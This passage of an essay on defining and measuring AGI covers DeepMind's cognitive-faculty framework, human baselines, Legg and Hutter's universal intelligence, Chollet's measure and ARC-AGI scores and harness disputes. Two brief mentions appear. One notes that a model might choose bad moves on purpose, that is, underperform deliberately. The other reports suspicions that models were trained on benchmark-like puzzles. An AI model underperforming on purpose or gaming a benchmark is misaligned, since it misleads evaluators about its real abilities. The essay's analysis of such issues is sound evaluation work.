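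Burnell and colleagues mention averaging as the simplest method but suggest that item-response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, might be more robust. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*))),

where *a* is the test-taker's ability and *d* the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the probability is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher it is 73%. The method makes it possible to compare test-takers who answered different questions, and it gives a margin of error. But it would not solve the problem of the half-blind system if testers still summed up perception as a single ability.

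Margins of error matter because an AI system may answer the same question differently each time. Google has since built a benchmark around this problem. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a set of 544 prompts in November. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that they are simple, everyday questions that a model should answer correctly every time. Even a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly will get ten out of ten only about 60% of the time if its attempts are independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

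### A competition for the missing tests

Good tests already existed for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving. The largest gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues opened a competition for tests of these five when they published the framework. It ran on Kaggle, Google's site for data science contests, and entrants had a month to submit, until 16 April 2026. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

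A test of metacognition called GAUGE won one grand prize, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer. GAUGE tests whether a model recognises that it is unsure and whether it then declines to answer. Its makers tried it on eight models, using questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

A model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it acts. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes a way round this that uses bets. Suppose that a right answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $3 and declining costs nothing. A player who wants the highest average winnings should answer only if the chance *p* of being right satisfies

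*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 > 0, or *p* > 75%.

If a model gives its confidence as 60% and answers anyway, either that figure is wrong or the model is not acting on it. The calculation assumes a rational player who is indifferent to risk, which may not be true of a language model.

zxsimon won a prize for another entry, Turn Bench, which tests executive functions with simple games. In one set, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake" and kept building. In a battle game, another model, Qwen3-30B, found the best match-up on its third turn but went on rechecking worse ones until about turn 13, when the rules reversed.

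All five people who tried the games found them trivial, so Turn Bench exposes a gap. But five people are too few for the human baseline the framework needs, because a sample of that size can place a machine only at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. zxsimon also acknowledges that the games do not closely match any real use, and that nobody has shown that the results stay stable when the instructions are reworded.

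Burnell and colleagues did not profile a real system, and tests like these are not enough to produce a profile. A profile requires validated tests of all ten faculties and a large human sample that has taken every test. The AGI Score at least provides published results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a full list of abilities.

### How the two lists of abilities differ

The AGI Score and DeepMind's framework both have ten categories, but no category covers quite the same ground in both:

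| AGI Score | Where the same abilities fall in DeepMind's list |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation |
| Mathematics | Reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition |
| Working memory | Mainly executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
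| Visual processing | Mainly perception |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation |
| Speed | Outside the list |

Attention and metacognition, like social ability, have no category of their own in the AGI Score. An overconfident model loses points for inventing facts, but a model earns none for recognising that it might be wrong. DeepMind's framework could describe the overconfident model as having an excellent memory but poor metacognition. That description is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the model, because a doctor who knows when to call a specialist is safer than an equally knowledgeable one who doesn't.

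The AGI Score is better at exposing an inability to store new memories, because it tests this ability as a separate category. DeepMind's memory faculty also includes knowledge of the world, at which language models excel, so a strong result on knowledge could offset a failure to retain anything new. That failure should still show up under the learning faculty, since Burnell and colleagues say systems should be able to keep what they learn.

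Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time. They leave it off their list because it also depends on hardware and network connections, and would measure response times separately on every faculty. The two frameworks also differ on images. The AGI Score gives points for producing an image, under visual processing, while Burnell and colleagues class direct image generation as something people cannot do.

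Creativity is also outside the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that people disagree about what makes a new idea good, and they cover creativity indirectly, through mental flexibility, knowledge and problem solving. Yet Hassabis treats creativity as the sign that AGI has arrived. In February 2026 he said he would look for "true creativity", including the ability to ask the right scientific questions, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). The framework includes generating new hypotheses as part of problem solving, but a system could be weak at this and still get a respectable problem-solving score overall.

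### Whether it matters how an answer is reached

Both DeepMind papers judge a system by what it does, not how it does it. Mitchell's warning about machines that pass the bar exam from memory is a reason to doubt this approach. Two programs could correctly answer the same 1,000 sums, one by adding and the other by looking up the answers in a stored list. They would get the same mark, but only the program that adds could do a sum that was not on the list.

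A defender of the principle can reply that the programs do differ in what they can do, but the test was too narrow to show it. Private, unfamiliar questions would expose the stored list. This reply works for arithmetic, where testers can easily make up new sums. It is weaker for open-ended work, because no test can cover every situation, and knowing how a system works may be the best guide to how it will handle untested ones.

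Burnell and colleagues do not keep entirely to the principle of judging systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They write that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. If one system reasoned and another matched patterns, and both solved every logic puzzle they were given, only the first would count as reasoning, though their scores would be the same. The faculty of generation includes producing internal thoughts, which they say may be impossible to evaluate. The 2023 grid has a similar exception. Calculator software is level 0 although it beats everyone at arithmetic, while Stockfish is level 5 for beating everyone at chess. Their levels differ because Stockfish counts as AI and calculator software does not, regardless of how well either performs.

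zxsimon doubts that language models have cognitive abilities at all, since these are skills of a mind. Human and machine intelligence look alike from the outside, zxsimon argues, but the resemblance breaks down once one looks inside. This is mainly an objection to the word "cognitive", and a low score on planning would still be worth knowing about under another name. But it also affects what the scores predict, since the decades of research that link people's test results to their success at work may not carry over to a machine that solves puzzles in a different way.

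The process matters for low scores too. A model might choose bad moves on purpose, or do better when the instructions make the stakes sound higher, so zxsimon treats a benchmark result as the product of a system's capability and how much of it the test brings out. Morris and colleagues wrote in a footnote that better methods for studying the inside of a network might make its processes measurable, and that such measurements might be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

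## The median human and other human comparisons

Any percentile depends on the comparison group. Sam Altman made the best-known choice when he compared AGI with a "median human", someone in the middle of the range.

### A co-worker from the middle of the range

Altman gave this definition in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman at a summit held by the venture capital firm Greylock. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the two discussed the confusion that rival definitions cause. Altman said that to him AGI was the equivalent of a median human you could hire as a co-worker, able to do anything you would be happy to have a remote colleague do.

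Criticism followed a year later, after New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quoted Altman calling AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The profile cited the phrase as an example of his tone-deafness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* reported that Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the comparison "a bit offensive". It also quoted a social media post complaining of its "eugenics/classist vibes". The article traces the phrase to a 2022 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast. This is probably a mistake, because the words it quotes closely match the summary of the Greylock interview.

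These critics disliked the ranking of people and the prospect of machines replacing those in the middle. Their objections are separate from whether the comparison works as a measurement. Any definition that uses percentiles ranks people in the same way.

The median human has some advantages as a measure over OpenAI's other definitions. It is a definite point, whereas the Charter and the 2023 post don't specify which humans to compare against. It is also stable, since a few brilliant people can raise a group's average a lot but barely move its median. And most people who have had a job know roughly what to expect of a colleague, who should be able to follow a vague instruction, ask when something is unclear and remember last week's meeting. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so it would have failed to remember the meeting.

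But Altman's fuller version mixes several standards. IBTimes UK quotes him saying that AGI could learn to be a doctor or "a very competent coder". A very competent coder is better than the median coder, let alone the median adult. The people a company would hire are also a selected group, so the median could be that of all adults or only of those hired.

Miessler argued in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* that someone with the median IQ of 100 could not be a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist, and that these jobs require an IQ nearer 120. On the usual scale, only about 9% of people score above 120. The threshold is Miessler's own estimate, but if it is even roughly right, Altman's median human could not do some of the jobs Altman had in mind. Miessler thought the important part of the definition was that this co-worker could be trained to do anything. That requirement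 is about learning, and it needs a limit on how much training is allowed, since people take years to become doctors.

In the interview, which Hoffman published as *AI for the Next Era*, Altman also predicted that language models would add to scientific knowledge, and he said that doubting this was the biggest mistake people were making about them. The median co-worker makes no scientific discoveries, so the prediction and the definition are consistent only if AI soon improves beyond AGI, or if thousands of tireless median workers can achieve what one cannot.

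### Everyone, or only people with the skill

The median adult sets a reasonable standard for everyday tasks, such as recognising a friend's face or following a story, but a very low one for specialised tasks. Most adults can't read Hungarian, so the median score on a Hungarian translation test would be zero, and a program that knew twenty words could beat it. Much the same is true of reading a brain scan or tuning a piano. A system could therefore outperform the median adult at many specialised jobs without being good enough at any of them to be hired.

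Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing a machine, from the Competent level upwards, only with adults who have the relevant skill. But skill comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how much of it a person needs to be included. Suppose that 1,000 adults take a test of translation from French, with these results:

| Group | People | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Know no French | 900 | 0 |
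| Remember some from school | 60 | 20 |
| Use it regularly at work | 30 | 60 |
| Translate for a living | 10 | 90 |

A system that scores 50 outperforms 960 of the 1,000 adults, placing it at the 96th percentile. Among the 100 who know any French, it outperforms 60, so it is at the 60th percentile and rates as Competent. It outperforms none of the 40 who use French in their jobs. All three results are correct, so a company could advertise the first while a translation agency could reject the system because of the third. The Expert rating that Morris and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 also depended on the choice of comparison group.

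Their scale also changes its reference group between the first two levels, from unskilled people to skilled adults. On the French test, if only the 40 people who use the language at work count as skilled, the Emerging level runs from 0 to 60 and includes both the program with twenty words and a fairly useful translator. Nearly every adult is skilled at recognising faces, so the two groups are almost the same for that task and the Emerging level almost disappears. Two systems at level 1 may therefore be very different distances from level 2.

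Comparing the machine with a different skilled group for each task also sets a combined standard that no single person meets. To count as Competent on a broad range of work, a system would have to translate as well as the median translator, keep accounts as well as the median accountant and read scans as well as the median radiologist. Nobody has trained for all of these trades, so a "Competent AGI" would be more capable than any human being, although its name suggests a middling worker. Morris and colleagues wrote that its arrival might bring rapid social change, which would be surprising if it only matched an average employee.

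Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid such a composite. They say they are not measuring "a superhuman aggregate" of everything well-educated people know, and their test leaves out specialised knowledge such as an accountant's or a radiologist's. It still requires a combination of abilities that one person may not have, since someone who does well on Raven's matrices may not be able to keep a beat.

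The definitions and frameworks discussed so far compare machines with at least seven groups:

| Reference group | Where it is used | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A median human one could hire | Altman's remark | The middle, of either all adults or employable ones |
| Unskilled people | Morris and colleagues, level 1 | Equal or somewhat better |
| Adults with the skill, task by task | Morris and colleagues, levels 2 to 4 | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile |
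| A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Burnell and colleagues | A percentile for each faculty, with no single pass mark |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | A separate pass mark for each task |
| Experienced professionals | GDPval | Wins and ties against one person's work |
| Nobel Prize winners | Amodei's "powerful AI" | Smarter, in most relevant fields |

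Which comparison group is hardest to beat depends on the task. A system could easily beat a representative sample of adults at law while losing to nearly every lawyer, but a Nobel Prize winner in physics might rank near the bottom of such a sample at recognising voices.

Burnell and colleagues come closest to using the general population as the comparison group, but their education requirement still raises the standard. If 20 of every 100 adults did not complete upper secondary education, and all 20 scored in the lower half on a test, the median of the remaining 80 would be at the 60th percentile of the original 100. In practice the shift would be smaller, because many people who left school early would score in the upper half. It would also vary by country with the share of adults who finished school, so a "representative sample" needs a named population.

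Excluding these people makes sense if the aim is to predict how a system will do at tasks that rely on schooling, but less sense if the aim is to test whether it has general intelligence at all. A farmer who left school at 14 plainly has general intelligence, even with a low score on most of the tests.

### Why few people are average at everything

"Median human" suggests a person who is at the median in every ability. Such people are rare, because someone who is ordinary in one ability is often better or worse in another. How rare they are depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated.

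Take the ten faculties in DeepMind's 2026 framework. By definition, half of the sample is above the median on each one. If the faculties were independent, so that a person's score on one revealed nothing about the others, being above the median on all ten would be like tossing ten heads in a row:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

If they were perfectly correlated, the same half of the sample would be above the median every time, and the answer would be 1/2. Human abilities are somewhere in between. A simple model shows what happens if every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. A person's score on faculty *i* is the sum of two parts,

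*z*ᵢ = *F* + *e*ᵢ,

where *F* is a general part that affects all ten scores and *e*ᵢ is a separate part for that faculty alone. All eleven parts (one *F* and ten *e*'s) are independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero. Any two scores then have half of their variation in common, which gives the correlation of 0.5, and the median score on every faculty is zero.

A person is above the median on all ten faculties if *F* + *e*ᵢ is greater than zero for every *i*, which means that −*F* is lower than all ten *e*'s. The bell curve is symmetrical, so −*F* behaves like another draw from it. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that −*F* is the lowest is 1 in 11, or about 9%. With *n* faculties, it would be 1 in *n* + 1.

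The same model gives the share of people who meet higher standards on all ten faculties, although these figures need a numerical calculation:

| Standard on all ten faculties | If independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Above the 80th percentile | 1 in about 10 million | 1 in about 120 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in about 600 |

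If the ten abilities were independent, the expected number of people above the 90th percentile on all of them would be less than one in the whole world. Even with a substantial correlation, very few people would meet every requirement on a long list, though each requirement is modest on its own. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. To find the real correlations, researchers would have to test the same people on all ten faculties.

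Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties in DeepMind's profiles has shown that it can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer people on all ten together. Suppose a system is exactly at the median on every faculty in a sample of 1,000 people, whose scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5. It outperforms 500 people on each faculty, but not the same 500 each time. It outperforms only about 91 people on all ten, and about 91 others outperform it on all ten. The remaining 818 or so are better than the system on some faculties and worse on others.

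The statement by Burnell and colleagues is therefore true of each faculty separately. In this model it is also true of the average across faculties, because half of the sample has a lower average than the system. But it is false if matching a person means doing at least as well as that person on every faculty. To match half of the sample that way, the system would have to be at about the 86th percentile on all ten faculties, or the 93rd if the faculties were independent.

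The median system would do worse than a randomly chosen member of the sample on at least one faculty about ten times out of eleven. Burnell and colleagues' claim about their strongest profile is more accurate. They write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample across the board. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, it would match about 93% of people on every one.

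Their weakest profile has the opposite problem. If scoring below the median on even one faculty indicates significant weakness, 10 people in 11 have significant weaknesses too. A lower threshold would be more sensible but still imperfect, because about 40% of people in the model are in the bottom tenth on at least one of the ten faculties.

A person below the median is usually a little slower or less accurate than average, whereas GPT-5 could not store new memories at all, so below-median scores are not evidence that people are as uneven as machines. Percentiles hide this difference, since the 1st percentile may include both someone who remembers half of a story and someone who remembers none of it. To show whether a system lacks an ability altogether, testers need to publish raw scores alongside the percentiles.

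### Getting a human baseline that means something

Anyone who publishes a percentile also has to recruit people, persuade them to try, and give them fair conditions. A poor human baseline usually makes a machine look better or worse than it is, and readers can't tell this from the final number.

Sample size is the easiest part to calculate. If a system is truly at percentile *p* (as a fraction) and the testers draw *n* people at random, the result will fall within about

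2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the truth in 95% of samples. For a system at the median, the margin is 10 percentage points with 100 people and about 3 with 1,000. The top of the range needs more people. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing nobody from the top 1%, so it cannot distinguish a system at the 99th percentile from one that beats everybody. And because a profile has ten faculties, an unlucky sample has ten chances to put a system on the wrong side of the median.

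The same people should take all the tests. If one group takes the memory tests and another the reasoning tests, researchers still get a valid percentile for each faculty, but they cannot count how many people the system matches on both. Testing ten faculties with several kinds of task each could take a participant days. People with full-time jobs or small children are less likely to finish, so the sample may become less representative as people drop out. Higher pay, shorter sessions and a check on who dropped out would help.

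Pay also affects effort. Suppose 20 of 100 participants receive a flat fee, click through the questions at random, and score below everyone who tries. The median of the whole group is then only the 37.5th percentile of the 80 who tried. A system that matches the published median appears average but scores below more than 60% of those who made an effort. Testers can encourage effort with bonuses for correct answers and include a few very easy questions to catch people who aren't reading. Online participants may also get answers from a chatbot, which would make the "human" baseline partly a measure of the chatbot's performance.

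Burnell and colleagues require that people and machines get the same instructions and tools, which rules out some unfair comparisons but does not always make a test equally fair. Prompt quality can change a result dramatically, as they note, and instructions that are clear to a person may not bring out a model's best performance. A ten-minute limit may be ample for a model but too short for someone who needs five minutes to read the question. Without the limit, the test measures what the person can do but not how long it takes.

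Repeated attempts can also make comparisons between models and people unfair. A model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier attempts, but a person can't. Comparing the best of a model's five attempts with a person's only attempt favors the model, because it gets more chances to be lucky. It is fairer to report the model's average score and how much its scores vary.

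Baselines taken from real work solve some of these problems and create others. Most of the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index were working for paying clients, so they had good reason to try. But because the researchers started with finished work of acceptable quality, the human success rate is 100% by design. A second freelancer given the same brief might fail some of the projects, especially those outside their specialism. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is therefore relative to people who had already succeeded at these particular jobs. To find out how it compares with freelancers in general, researchers would have to hire new ones at random for the same projects and count how many of their results a client would accept.

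## Defining AGI by how well a system learns

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, and see the skills a system already has as only the result of that ability. For example, two people may get the same mark in a French exam, one after six months of study and the other after six years. They would have the same percentile, although most people would call the first a much better learner. By this definition, a machine could outperform people on every test described so far because its makers had prepared it for each one, and still not be generally intelligent.

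### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition condensed from dozens of earlier ones. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning $1 if it is right. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

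Their measure adds up an agent's success across all such environments and gives the simple ones more weight:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- Υ(*π*) is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*;
- *E* is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward of more than 1;
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*;
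- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns does better on average under their weighting.

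The chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because it earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

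The weights matter a great deal. Suppose that only two environments exist, X with complexity 1 and Y with complexity 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent B's score is then 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.225:

| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score | Score if X and Y swap complexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.525 |

The ranking reverses in the last column because complexity depends on the reference machine. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in one word, while another needs pages. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. In the example, each complexity changes by only two bits, but this changes each weight fourfold, which is enough to reverse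 the ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design, has the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on another. The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's usual first move leads to no reward ever again and any other first move leads to full reward. If a reference machine can describe this environment very briefly, the environment gets nearly all the weight in the score.

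Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". They also call their rigged machines unnatural, so an ordinary programming language might still give sensible rankings. But nobody has found a principled way to tell a natural machine from a rigged one. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects an earlier step in the argument, the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

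No one can calculate the score exactly, either. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the score and acknowledged that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

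Universal intelligence also rewards learning only indirectly. A slow learner misses rewards, but an agent that knows the answers from the start misses none, even if it learns nothing during the test. For example, Leike and Hutter note that if later rewards count for little, a program could score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table.

### Chollet's definition

To distinguish a system that learns from one that looks up stored answers, a measure has to account for what the system knew beforehand. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built his definition around this requirement in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, because nobody is born knowing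 chess, but a chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to adapt. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *D* / (*B* + *E*) ].

Here *ω* is the value placed on the task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The sum covers every course of training that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*. *B* is the share of the solution that the system contains before training, and *E* is the amount of new, relevant information it receives during training. *D*, the difficulty of generalising, is how much of the solution the system must still work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that would have performed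 perfectly in training.

Suppose that two systems always learn the same task to the same standard, and that *ω* and *θ* are both 1. The first starts with little knowledge (*B* = 0.1, *E* = 0.5, *D* = 0.6), and the second starts with most of the answer (*B* = 0.6, *E* = 0.2, *D* = 0.2):

- first system: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1;
- second system: 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25.

They end up equally skilled, but the first counts as four times as intelligent on this task. A system that contains the whole solution at the start has a *D* of zero, so its score is zero.

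*D*, *B* and *E* all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either. He offers it as a guide to designing tests and ties it to a chosen range of tasks. The person measuring assigns values to these tasks, which for human-like intelligence would be ones that matter to people. The choice is still arbitrary, like the choice of reference machine, but critics can see a list of tasks and argue about it.

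Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. A wise judge near retirement, for example, may learn new software slowly.

### Puzzles with three examples

Chollet's paper introduced a benchmark now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, such as by completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the most common shape. The player then receives a new grid and has at most three attempts to draw the correct result cell by cell. The score is the share of tasks solved exactly.

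The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. They draw on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them. His early evidence that people could solve the tasks was thin, since it came from three people with high IQs, at least one of whom had solved each task. He also acknowledged that nobody had shown what a good score predicts.

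*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, reviews past scores. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, helped by test-time training, which adjusts a network on each puzzle's few examples before it answers. Ordinary language models still did poorly. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were the breakthrough. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, about level with the best earlier result.

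ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format and scoring as the first version but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each was solvable. In the 2025 competition, the winning team scored 24%, far below the 85% needed for the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the refinement loop the year's defining method. In this loop, a program proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries to improve it. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

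Such rapid progress could mean that models had become better learners or that developers had trained them heavily on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both benchmarks, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, used ARC-AGI's own code for which number stands for which colour, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the benchmark.

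### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

The third version replaces puzzles with 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use a wider range of mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less.

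The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, paying each person at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

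The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because someone who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. For each level,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. In practice the testers stop a run after five times the human number, at which point a success is worth only 4%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count.

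Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it took twice as many actions as the baseline on those three levels, it would score 10%. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus that can offset inefficiency on other levels, but the score for a game can't exceed 100%.

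The scoring rule changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original, which used the second-best of ten players as its baseline and gave no bonus. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led with 0.37%. In the revised paper of April 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, follows the scores into the summer and calls the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with other models:

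| Model | Score under ARC Prize's standard conditions |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rise took about six months, and researchers disagree about which ability it reflects. The foundation designed the games to be hard to reason about and easy to see, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. If so, a low score might partly reflect the difficulty of recognising objects in a grid of numbers, which a person sees as a picture. An experiment at Duke University counts against this, at least for the largest models. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1%, even though the game presented its grids in the same way.

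### Two scores for one model

On another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero with or without the Duke harness. The foundation concluded that such a harness measures the intelligence of its builders, and at first excluded harnesses from its official results. Each model received the same short prompt and could carry only its own written reply from one turn to the next.

OpenAI objected to the official test set-up in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its models do much of their reasoning in a hidden form, which the set-up discarded after every action. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings available to its customers. One keeps the hidden reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3%, against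 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title says "tripled", so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

In a reply that The Decoder reads as a concession, Chollet rejected any harness built for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that anyone can use, provided that testers report them and their cost, even though different companies' models then run under different conditions.

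When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, the foundation therefore tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 games that outsiders have not seen. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and the Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
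|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning per turn hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

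Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because every model works under the same restriction. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on notes after every move. With only notes, they would probably have done much worse. Even so, the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% suggests that the model often fails to write down what it will need.

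### Why a solved benchmark is not proof of AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This is fair for the adapter by the foundation's own measure. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. According to the April paper, an AI would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency on games it had not seen before.

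ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had said from the start that solving a benchmark would not prove a system is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a narrow range of skills. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal, unlike most of what people learn at work or at home. The foundation now plans tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

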